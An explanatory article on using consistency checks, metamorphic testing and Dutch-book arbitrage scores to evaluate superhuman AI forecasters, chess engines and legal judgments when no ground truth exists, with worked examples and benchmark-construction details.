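# Consistency and coherence checks as partial substitutes for ground truth in judging superhuman systems

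## Judging answers when no answer key exists

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions stand in a relation that the correct answers must satisfy. Examiners use such checks when they lack ground truth, meaning the correct answers. The usual way to evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This method fails when the system's judgments are better than those of any available grader. It also fails, at least for a while, when the questions are about events that have not happened yet.

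Judging answers without an answer key is part of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose abilities match or exceed their own. Consistency and coherence checks are older than this field and draw on software testing, probability theory and the psychology of judgment. They can expose some mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer, but they miss others.

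### Why the key can be missing

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried the method on forecasting, chess and legal decisions, each of which lacks ground truth for a different reason. A forecast about 2035 will eventually have a correct answer, but nobody can check it now, when someone might want to act on it.

With best play on both sides, every chess position leads to a win, a draw or a loss. For most positions no person can work out which, and a strong engine is a better judge than anyone who might check its answer. A real answer key exists only for positions with few pieces left (six or fewer in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016). For these, tablebases, which programmers build by working backwards from finished games, give perfect play. In other positions engines play strong moves, but usually with no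 guarantee that they are the best ones.

People disagree about what makes a legal decision right. Appeal courts overturn judgments, and critics differ over how much fairness should count relative to accuracy. Bail decisions are also hard to check because if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed another crime. Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists but is unknown, which is debatable for legal and moral questions. Checks on such questions must therefore rest on a weaker assumption, that answers should satisfy a relation every reasonable view of the right answer would respect. For example, a longer criminal record should not help a suspect get bail.

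### Winning games and judging positions

Chess engines are superhuman, which anyone can confirm by counting their wins. But a win depends on a whole series of moves, so it doesn't show whether the engine judged any particular position correctly. An engine can misjudge a position and still win if the opponent fails to exploit the error or the position never comes up.

Fluri and colleagues looked for such errors in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it, because the player has no choice. In 400,000 positions from a database of real games, the rating shifted by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%, or some 40 positions. The engine did worse on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling. Rotating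 or reflecting the board in these positions doesn't affect the game, but the ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move, but its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero once that move was made.

These blunders are rare, and they depend on how long the engine searches. Leela examined only 400 positions for each rating, which is enough for superhuman play but well short of its full strength. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier set of similar tests on Stockfish, another leading engine. It reproduced the original inconsistencies at a shallow search depth, found the engine much more consistent at greater depths, and concluded that the method is "not yet an effective technique for finding faults of Stockfish". An inconsistent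 pair of ratings shows that at least one of them is wrong, but the cause may be a short search rather than a defect in the program.

Longer search does not remove every error either. In a puzzle discussed in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced checkmate even after analysing 60 million positions. The human examiners knew the solution to this puzzle, but they would not have known the answer for a typical game position.

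### The general form of a consistency check

Fluri and colleagues introduce the idea with a football example. Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the system must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gives 40%, at least one of its two forecasts is wrong, and an examiner can see this without knowing anything about Argentina's players.

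The general form is as follows. Take questions x₁, …, xₙ with correct answers y₁, …, yₙ, which may be unknown. Find a relation P among questions and a relation Q among answers such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

The examiner then puts the questions to the system, which returns f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and checks whether Q holds among these answers. In the football case, P is the fact that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is the requirement that the first probability be no larger than the second. The examiner must be able to verify P and Q but does not need to know any of the y's, which is the method's whole attraction.

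A question tuple is a set of related questions that an examiner scores together. A set of answers that breaks the required relation is a violation. A hard constraint is a relation that always holds among correct answers, as in the World Cup example. A soft constraint usually holds among good answers but has legitimate exceptions. Fluri and colleagues mostly use hard constraints, so that every violation they find is a real error, and accept that they will find fewer errors.

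### What a violation proves and what a pass leaves open

A violation of Q shows that at least one answer in the tuple is wrong. If every answer were correct, the system's answers would be y₁, …, yₙ, and Q would hold among them.

The probabilities also show how large the error must be. Let p be the correct probability that Argentina wins and q the correct probability that it survives the group stage, so p is at most q. The system gave 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Its overstatement of the first (0.5 − p) and its understatement of the second (q − 0.4) add up to 0.1 + (q − p), which is at least 0.1. At least one of the two forecasts is therefore off by five percentage points or more, though the calculation doesn't show whether it is the first, the second or both.

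The "correct" answer here is best understood as the probability that the available evidence supports. If the standard were whether Argentina actually wins, every forecast other than 0% or 100% would be wrong, and the check would add very little. Evidence may not always fix one exact probability, but the forecasts of 50% and 40% are still a violation, because no assignment of probabilities that obeys the ordinary rules could include both.

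The proof also works only if P is true of the questions. If an examiner rewords a question and accidentally changes its meaning, different answers to the two versions may both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies both the World Cup relation and the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, without knowing anything about the events. A more capable system can pass because the examiner did not ask the questions on which it fails, or because its errors are consistent with one another, since every answer in a coherent set can be false. A single counterexample shows that a system is inconsistent, but proving that it satisfies a relation for all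 possible inputs is computationally hard for most properties, and would not establish that any of the answers was true.

### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. They call a procedure for determining whether a program's output is correct a test oracle, and Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that testers often have none in practice. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) took up her point and proposed creating new tests from those a program had already passed, which testers had generally paid little further attention to.

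One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that its answer is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the ends and run the program again. If it returns 14 one way and 12 the other, at least one answer is wrong. If the route of length 12 uses real links and their lengths add up to 12, then 14 cannot be the shortest distance. Checking this takes information about the network that isn't always available, and even then 12 may also be wrong.

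A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function in their survey of the field. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can compare a program's values for sin(12) and sin(π − 12) without knowing the correct value of either.

Chen and colleagues also discuss program checkers, which are separate programs that inspect another program's output. They note that if a checker rejects an output, the output is definitely incorrect, but acceptance does not guarantee that it is correct. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. Their addition is to apply it to answers beyond human knowledge, whereas in most earlier work on machine learning the right answer could be obtained with some effort or expense.

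### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists have long used two standards to study human judgment, and both apply directly to AI systems. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) describes the version of this distinction that Kenneth Hammond promoted. Correspondence is agreement with the facts, such as whether a patient had the disease or a war broke out. Coherence is agreement with logic or another formal model, and above all internal consistency. Hammond observed that researchers can study coherence even where "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact". He also thought that the verdict depended largely on the choice of standard, since people tend to look irrational when psychologists test their coherence and well adapted when they test their correspondence. Examiners of AI systems should expect something similar, and should not report a result on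 one standard as if it were a result on the other.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call coherence and correspondence the gold standards and add two silver standards for cases such as a doctor's diagnosis or a judge's sentence, where the gold standards may be unavailable. A good judge should give similar answers to similar cases, which they call consistency, and different answers to different cases, which they call discrimination. They cite an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for a repeated case differed by no more than 10 percentage points 62% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time. The experimenters could not learn the patients' outcomes, but they could tell that some of these estimates must have been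 well off. Discrimination is a useful addition because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass the consistency test but fail this one.

### Four measures

Invariance is one of the measures that examiners can use with only the system's answers. A system is invariant if it gives the same answer when only irrelevant features of the question change, such as its wording. For example, a chess engine is invariant to rotation if it rates a pawnless position the same after the board is rotated.

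Language models do very badly on that test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pairs of pawnless positions in which the second was the first rotated by 180 degrees. Even the best model rated only 10.6% of the pairs within 300 centipawns (three pawns) of each other. Many of the failures were refusals in which a model wrongly called a legal position illegal. One flaw in the test is that 223 of the original positions formally allowed castling and their rotated versions did not, so those pairs were only approximately equivalent. The flaw doesn't explain the result, because even if all 53 pairs on which the best model was consistent came from the 277 unaffected pairs, it failed on four-fifths of those.

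Stated probabilities are probabilistically coherent if at least one probability distribution fits them all. A 70% chance of rain is coherent with a 30% chance of no rain, but not with a 40% chance. Answers can be coherent in pairs but incoherent together. If a forecaster gives each of three teams a 40% chance of winning the same tournament, any two of those chances sum to 80%, which is possible, but all three sum to 120%. Incoherent probabilities expose whoever states them to a Dutch book, a set of bets at those probabilities that loses them money whatever happens.

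The other two measures need outcomes. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, a forecaster who gave each of the 48 teams at the 2026 World Cup a one-in-48 chance of winning was perfectly calibrated on those 48 questions, and also coherent.

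The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. In the World Cup example, Argentina reached the final and lost 1–0 to Spain after extra time, according to FIFA's *Spain complete unprecedented global double* (2026), so "wins the tournament" is coded 0 and "survives the group stage" is coded 1. The incoherent forecaster, who said 50% and 40%, gets a Brier score of (0.5² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.305. A coherent forecaster who said 90% and 95% would get a worse score of (0.9² + 0.05²)/2, or about 0.406, though two questions are far too few to rank forecasters.

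## Choosing the relations and writing the questions

An examiner has to choose the relations to check and then write questions that satisfy them. Most of the relations come from probability theory. Writing the questions is harder, because one careless phrase can make a consistent system look inconsistent.

### Relations between forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) tested language models on ten relations between probabilities. In one of its question tuples, P is the United States passing a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before January 1, 2028, and Q is Canada implementing a nationwide AI policy before the same date. To run all ten checks, we add a third event, R, which is Mexico implementing such a policy too. f(P) is the probability that a forecaster gives to P. The last column shows invented numbers for one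 coherent forecaster, who gives P a 40% chance and Q a 50% chance.

| Check | Question added | Required relation | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the United States fail to pass the law before 2028? | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Before 2028 begins, will the United States have passed the law? | f(P) = f(P reworded) | 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Consequence | Will the United States pass the law before 2029? | f(P) ≤ f(consequence of P) | 0.4 ≤ 0.45 |
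| And | Will both P and Q occur? | max(f(P) + f(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ f(both) ≤ min(f(P), f(Q)) | 0 ≤ 0.3 ≤ 0.4 |
| Or | Will at least one of P and Q occur? | max(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ f(at least one) ≤ min(1, f(P) + f(Q)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.6 ≤ 0.9 |
| AndOr | Will both occur? Will at least one occur? | f(P) + f(Q) = f(both) + f(at least one) | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.6 |
| But | Will Canada implement its policy without the United States passing the law? | f(at least one) = f(P) + f(Q but not P) | 0.6 = 0.4 + 0.2 |
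| Cond | Given that the United States passes the law, will Canada implement its policy? | f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(both) | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 |
| CondCond | Given that both occur, will Mexico implement a policy? Will all three occur? | f(P) × f(Q given P) × f(R given both) = f(all three) | 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| ExpEvidence | Given that Canada implements its policy, will the United States pass the law? And given that Canada does not? | f(P) = f(P given Q) × f(Q) + f(P given not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) | 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 |

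The bounds in the And row come from how far two events can overlap. The chance that both happen cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one. If P has a 70% chance and Q an 80% chance, the chance that both happen must be at least 50%, because the two chances add up to 150% and the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed 100%. ExpEvidence (short for expected evidence) relies on the fact that Canada will either implement its policy or not. Today's forecast for the United States must therefore be the average of the forecasts given each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome.

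Some of these relations catch errors that others miss. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to P, 60% to Q, 30% to both and 80% to at least one. These answers satisfy the And and Or bounds but fail the AndOr equation, because 60 + 60 is 120 and 30 + 80 is only 110. The equation can't replace the bounds either. If P and Q had 50% each, answers of 60% for both and 40% for at least one would satisfy it, even though both events can't be more likely than at least one of them. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten relations and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. Cond, for instance, requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both events, but this forecaster answers 0.5. An examiner who has room for only a few checks should include at least one of those three.

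Fluri and colleagues used a further relation, Bayes' rule:

f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(Q) × f(P given Q).

Each side equals the probability that both events occur, so the examiner can test the conditional forecasts without asking about the combination. In the running example, 0.4 × 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.6 both equal 0.3. A forecaster who mixed up the two conditional questions and answered 0.75 to each would get 0.3 on one side and 0.375 on the other. In one of their tuples, the questions were whether the Republicans would win the 2024 US presidential election, whether they would win the popular vote, and how likely each was given the other.

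### Relations between quantities and between decisions

Some relations concern numbers other than probabilities. Fluri and colleagues asked models to predict the men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Since a record can only get faster, the answers must satisfy

f(2025) ≥ f(2028) ≥ f(2032) ≥ f(2036) ≥ f(2040).

Monotonicity over time requires that the predicted record for a race never get slower from one date to a later one. A forecaster who predicts a 100-metre record of 9.55 seconds for 2032 and 9.57 for 2036 breaks this relation, however fast anyone turns out to run. For a running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, the prediction must never fall. The relation can fail for official records, because athletics authorities can annul a record for doping, as they did with Ben Johnson's in 1989, and the official record then gets slower. Asking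 for the fastest time that anyone will have run avoids this problem.

A relation can also order decisions, such as requiring that a worse criminal record not help a suspect get bail. Let d be 0 for denying bail, 1 for undecided and 2 for granting it. If record x′ is worse than record x, then d(x′) ≤ d(x). To test this, Fluri and colleagues took the cases of 1,560 real suspects and wrote ten variants of each, five with a better record and five with a worse one. Each variant changed one or two of four features (the current charge, the number of prior crimes, and the numbers of juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges) and kept everything else, including age and sex, the same. For example, a pair of questions could be whether a man with two prior convictions should get bail, and whether the same man should get it with three.

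The order is partial because many records can't be compared. A suspect with five old convictions and a petty theft charge is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than one with no convictions and a burglary charge. The check doesn't cover such pairs, and an examiner who added them would be imposing a view of how judges should weigh past convictions against the current charge.

### Hard and soft constraints in practice

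Fluri and colleagues adapted their prompts from earlier studies that asked whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. They asked instead whether he should get bail, because more past crimes need not mean a higher risk of reoffending. The risk might conceivably fall beyond some number of crimes, though they think this unlikely. But rewarding someone with bail for an extra crime is unfair whatever the statistics show, so the same pair of records gives a hard constraint under the bail question and only a soft one under the reoffending question.

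Choosing between hard and soft constraints involves a trade-off between soundness and completeness. A set of checks is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it misses none. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a set of questions. Hard constraints might flag 20 answers, all of them wrong, while softer ones might flag 90, of which 60 are wrong. The softer set finds three times as many errors but also raises 30 false alarms, which someone who understands the subject has to sort out. When the system knows more than its examiners, there may be no such person, which is a good reason to start with hard constraints. The argument for soft ones gets stronger as systems improve. Fluri and colleagues expect that errors may become so rare that examiners will have to accept some unsound checks and have people or trustworthy models vet the reported violations.

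Checks based on exact equations still need some tolerance because forecasters may round their answers. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often answered in multiples of 5%. If a forecaster who does so gives 35% to P and 35% to Q given P, the Cond relation requires 12.25% for P and Q together, which is not a multiple of 5%. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a tuple as failed only when the mismatch exceeds a threshold. For negation near even odds, the threshold is about the mismatch between giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

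### Producing questions in bulk

Writing thousands of related questions by hand would take too long, so Paleka and colleagues used language models for most of the work. They began with base questions, each with a title, a body explaining what counts as a yes, and a resolution date. Some came from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites. The researchers kept only questions that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between May 1 and August 15, 2024. More than 500 qualified, and 242 of those passed a quality filter.

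A second set of questions came from news. OpenAI's gpt-4o picked out suitable articles from 1,019 published in July and August 2024 and drafted questions from them, of which 221 remained after further filtering. News mostly covers things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions would have been yes. To balance them, gpt-4o wrote variants that changed one or two details, such as turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. This brought the total to 4,763. Another model with internet access then looked up the answers, which left 2,621 questions.

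For the third set, gpt-4o generated questions from six examples and a few topic tags, such as "Brazil" or "NBA". The researchers removed near-duplicates by comparing the titles automatically, then had the model write a body and resolution date for each remaining question.

The researchers then built the tuples. A negation or paraphrase needs one base question, but most of the other checks need two or three. Combining questions at random would have produced odd results, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid this, a model scored candidate combinations from 0 to 10 on how sensible it would be to ask about them together. The researchers ranked 2,000 combinations and kept the top 200 for each check. This filter keeps the questions close to those that people actually ask, but it doesn't make the checks any sounder,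 because the laws of probability apply equally to absurd combinations. The filter was not very strict, since one published tuple links the space industry's revenue to which party controls the US House of Representatives after the 2026 midterms.

Then gpt-4o wrote the combined questions. Its instructions warned that "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a choice between the two, and recommended "Will either of the following occur?" instead. They also required the new question to include every detail from both question bodies, because the forecaster would not see the originals. Ordinary code set the resolution date, for example by taking the later of the two.

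Finally, another call to a language model checked whether each tuple had the intended logical structure. Under the instructions for the Consequence check, the model had to reject a supposed consequence that depended on an extra assumption. For example, if at least half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, it follows that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents only if one assumes a figure for the world's population. The model also had to reject a supposed consequence that was merely a vaguer version of the first question. The weakness of this step is that gpt-4o both wrote and checked the tuples, so if it misread a phrase when writing one, it might well misread the phrase again when checking it.

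With this pipeline, Paleka and colleagues made 500 tuples for each of the ten checks, 200 from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news questions. They also built a benchmark that nobody can mark until 2028. It has 900 base questions, including whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 1, 2028, and 300 tuples per check, or 3,000 in all. A model that has seen the questions in training can't have memorised the answers, because they aren't known yet. A developer could still train a model to pass these checks, so the researchers suggest that a future version keep some questions secret. The benchmark will also get easier as events settle more of the questions, because a well-informed forecaster can then answer close to 0% or 100%, and such answers are easy to keep consistent.

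Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoided model-written tuples. They asked about a stock's return on a future day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns, and divided the possible values into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Each question concerns whether the return will fall in a given set of bins. Four bins have 16 subsets, and leaving out the impossible event and the certain one gives 14 questions. Every logical relation among the questions follows from the bins they include. The design also allows a more thorough test, because Andrews and Sarkar could check whether all 14 answers are coherent together, whereas Paleka and colleagues checked selected relations. However, it suits a narrow range of subjects, since few political or scientific questions divide into bins as neatly as stock returns do.

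### How a faulty tuple creates a false violation

Paleka and colleagues illustrate their format with a Metaculus question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The deadline is "before 2030" in the title but "on or before December 31, 2030" in the body, so a landing in June 2030 would meet only the second deadline.

Suppose a model writes two versions of this question, one following the title and the other following the body, and the examiner scores them as paraphrases. A careful forecaster gives a 10% chance of a landing before 2030 and another 10% chance of a first landing during 2030, so it answers 10% to the first version and 20% to the second. Both answers are reasonable, but the paraphrase check requires them to be equal and reports a ten-point violation, which is above the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use. The correct relation between the two versions is Consequence,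 because a landing before 2030 is also a landing by the end of 2030, and the answers satisfy it because 10% is no more than 20%. The faulty check would also pass a forecaster who ignores the dates and answers 10% to both, although those answers leave no chance of a first landing in 2030.

Changing the resolution source can also change the answer. The Mars question requires SpaceX to confirm the landing. A rewording that required NASA to confirm it could have a different answer if NASA stayed silent, and a good forecaster would allow for that. A single word can make a difference too. In a published example, Fluri and colleagues treat "at least 100 deaths" and "no less than 100 casualties" in a conflict between the United States and China as equivalent. Casualties often include the wounded, so the second event could be much more likely than the first.

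A negation check can report false violations when its two questions allow a third outcome. Suppose an examiner asks whether a company's shares will rise or hold steady on a certain day in 2036, and whether they will fall on that day. If the company has gone bankrupt or left the stock exchange by then, the shares will do neither. A forecaster who puts the chance of that at 20% and otherwise considers a fall as likely as not will answer 40% to each question. The answers add up to 80%, so the check reports a 20-point violation even though they are consistent.

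The examiner can repair the pair by asking whether the shares will fail to rise or hold steady for any reason, including that they no longer trade. The forecaster then answers 60%, and the sum is 100%. The examiner can also add a third question about whether the shares will have stopped trading, and require the three answers to sum to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar had this problem with questions about returns two, five and ten years ahead. They told the models to treat every probability as conditional on the stock still being listed and having a valid return on the day. Under that wording the forecaster answers 50% to each of the original two questions, but the check no longer tests the forecaster's estimate of whether the company will survive.

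Questions about elections need the same care. A forecaster who gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 48% chance of winning the presidency is not being inconsistent, because someone else might win.

### Auditing a sample by hand

A few faulty tuples can account for a large share of the reported violations, because even a consistent forecaster tends to appear to fail them. This share grows as forecasters improve and commit fewer real violations. Suppose 40 of 1,000 tuples are faulty, and a consistent forecaster would appear to fail 30 of those. If a forecaster is inconsistent on 10% of the 960 sound tuples, the examiner will see 96 real violations and 30 false ones, so about a quarter of the reports are wrong. If a better forecaster is inconsistent on only 2%, the examiner will see about 19 real violations and the same 30 false ones, so most of the reports are wrong.

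The examiner should therefore read a random sample of all tuples to see how many are faulty, and a sample of the reported violations to see how many are false. Reading only the violations would leave in the data any faulty tuples that a careless forecaster passes. Once an auditor finds a faulty tuple, the examiner should drop it for every system under test.

The auditors should read each question's full body as well as its title, but should not see the system's answers, which might influence their judgment. For each tuple, they should try to describe a possible future in which the supposed relation fails. A paraphrase fails if one version resolves yes and the other no, a negation fails if both questions resolve the same way, and a consequence fails if the first event happens and the second doesn't. Comparing the questions piece by piece helps: the event, any numerical threshold, the place,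 the deadline, who confirms the outcome, and what happens if nobody does. Two people should do this separately, and if they cannot agree on what a question means, the examiner should rewrite or discard it.

Paleka and colleagues used a review form of this kind for their base questions, with space to note ambiguities, missing edge cases and badly chosen criteria. In one example, a question about facial recognition in Britain accepted reports from "at least three major news organizations" and gave a few examples. The reviewer asked which organisations would count and rewrote the question with a list of six. Paleka and colleagues also report that the automated look-up of outcomes was wrong less than 5% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the tuples were logically sound.

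If the auditors read 100 randomly chosen tuples and find no fault, the true rate of faulty tuples could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). For the better forecaster above, a 3% rate would make more than half of the reported violations false. When a system rarely fails, the examiner should therefore read every violation before reporting it.

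## Scoring incoherence as a guaranteed betting loss

Counting violations is a crude way to measure incoherence, because it treats probabilities for two mutually exclusive outcomes that sum to 112% the same as ones that sum to 180%. A better measure is how much an opponent could win without risk if the stated probabilities were used as betting prices.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a parliament will pass a certain bill this year and, in answer to a separate question, a 60% chance that it will not. Suppose also that the forecaster will buy or sell any amount of a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes, and of another that pays $1 if it does not, each at a price equal to the stated probability. An opponent sells the forecaster half of each ticket for 30 cents, collecting 60 cents in all, and later pays out 50 cents on whichever ticket wins. The opponent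 makes 10 cents whether or not the bill passes, or 0.10 per unit staked, since the two half tickets total one unit of stake. If the forecaster had given 40% to both outcomes, the opponent would have bought the two half tickets for a total of 40 cents and collected 50.

Bets of this kind form a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that the probabilities stated for any finite collection of events are coherent, meaning they fit some probability distribution, if and only if no set of bets at those prices makes a profit in every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and credits John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman with independently proving in 1955 that coherent prices are safe from such bets.

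If prices are coherent, no combination of bets can make money in every outcome. Coherent prices fit some probability distribution, and under that distribution each ticket's price equals its average payout, so every bet has an expected profit of zero. Any combination of bets then also has an expected profit of zero, which would be impossible if it made money in every outcome.

The other half of the theorem has a geometric proof. The forecaster's two answers can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.6). The right answers will be (1, 0) if the bill passes and (0, 1) if it does not. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these two points, which form the line segment between them, and (0.6, 0.6) lies off that segment. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape with flat sides. If a forecast lies outside the shape, a flat boundary can separate it from the shape, and the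 tilt of that boundary gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

### Finding the best bets

At fixed prices, an opponent who doubles the stakes doubles the profit, so any incoherence at all would be worth an unlimited sum. Andrews and Sarkar solve this by capping the total stake at one unit. They list the events 1 to n that the forecaster was asked about, and the finest outcomes 1 to m that those events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. The arbitrage profit is

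ℓ(p) = max over b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee across all choices of bets. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

The bettor's profit is 0.4b₁ − 0.6b₂ if the bill passes and −0.6b₁ + 0.4b₂ if it does not. These average −0.1(b₁ + b₂), which can't exceed 0.10 when the stakes total at most one. The smaller profit can't exceed the average, so 0.10 is the largest profit anyone could guarantee, and selling half a unit of each ticket achieves it.

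Andrews and Sarkar also show that the same number measures a distance:

ℓ(p) = min over coherent q of [ max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ].

That is, the largest guaranteed profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities p to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any one answer. For the bill, the nearest coherent forecast is 50/50, which moves each answer by 10 points. If some coherent forecast q is right, the bettor's expected profit is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which can't be more than the largest gap between q and p because the stakes total at most one unit. A guaranteed profit can't be more than the expected profit, so no Dutch book can guarantee more than the distance to any coherent forecast. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, shows that the best bets guarantee exactly the distance to the nearest one.

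The second formula is more useful to an examiner who lacks ground truth. The correct probabilities are coherent, so at least one stated probability must be off by at least the arbitrage profit. The incoherent World Cup forecaster, who said 50% and 40%, has an arbitrage profit of 0.05, which matches the minimum error of five points calculated earlier. The formula also limits how much of a score an examiner can attribute to rounding. A coherent forecaster who rounds to the nearest 5% moves each answer by at most 2.5 points, so rounding alone can't produce a score above 0.025. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers that limit to 0.00005.

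In one of their real cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's scaled return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. At these prices, the bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a unit of the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on that range and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it lands outside both, no bet pays. The bettor therefore keeps about 0.0111 in every case. The nearest coherent forecast raises each of the first two probabilities by that amount and lowers the third by the same.

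The profit is a third of the mismatch because the bettor must spread a one-unit stake over three tickets. A relation among more probabilities therefore gives a lower score for the same mismatch. If an event and its negation sum to 110%, the mismatch is 10 points and the score is 0.05. The forecaster in the previous section gave 60% to each of two events, 30% to both happening and 80% to at least one happening. That mismatch is also 10 points, but the score is only 0.025.

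Adding events to the set can raise the score but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. The earlier forecaster who gave each of three teams a 40% chance of winning the same tournament scores zero on any two of those answers. With all three, a bettor who sells a third of a unit of the bet on each team collects 0.40 and pays out at most 0.33, so the score rises to about 0.067. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

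A score of zero is also a stronger result than passing a list of separate checks. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that de Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, so the linear program covers everything that coherence requires of a given set of answers. If the score is zero, no further coherence test of the same answers can find a violation.

### A market maker that moves its prices

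Paleka and colleagues needed a score that also covered conditional questions and accounted for how close a probability is to 0 or 1. They treat the forecaster as a market maker that changes its prices as people trade, instead of capping the stakes. The economist Robin Hanson introduced this kind of market maker in 2002. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event occurs and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not, using natural logarithms. This limits the market maker's losses, because the further a trader pushes a price towards one outcome, the more the trader loses if the other occurs. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by choosing where to move the prices.

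In the bill example, the trader moves both prices from 60% to 50%. If the bill passes, the trader loses 0.182 on the first question, because log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and earns log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the second. The net profit is 0.041, and by symmetry the trader earns the same if the bill fails.

For any event P and its negation, the trader should move the prices to some p and 1 − p that give equal profits in the two outcomes. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

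V = −2 log( √[f(P)(1 − f(not P))] + √[(1 − f(P)) f(not P)] ).

The score is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.010, while answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, although both sums are off by 0.10. The linear program gives both pairs 0.05. The logarithmic score separates them because the answer about the negation implies a second probability for P. The two probabilities for P are 50% and 40% in the first pair, and 89% and 99% in the second. In the second pair, the chance of P not happening is therefore 11% on one answer and 1% on the other. If P is a dam surviving the winter, that difference would matter to someone deciding whether to evacuate the valley.

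Conditional questions fit into the same scheme because a bet on "Q given P" is called off if P does not happen. If a forecaster answers 50% to everything, including P, Q given P, and P and Q together, a trader can move these three prices to about 58%, 63% and 37%, which satisfy the Cond relation. The trader earns 0.069 whether both events occur, only P occurs, or P fails and the conditional bet is called off. Most of the other checks have no manageable formula, so Paleka and colleagues have a computer adjust the prices gradually, keeping the profit equal in every outcome, until the prices are consistent.

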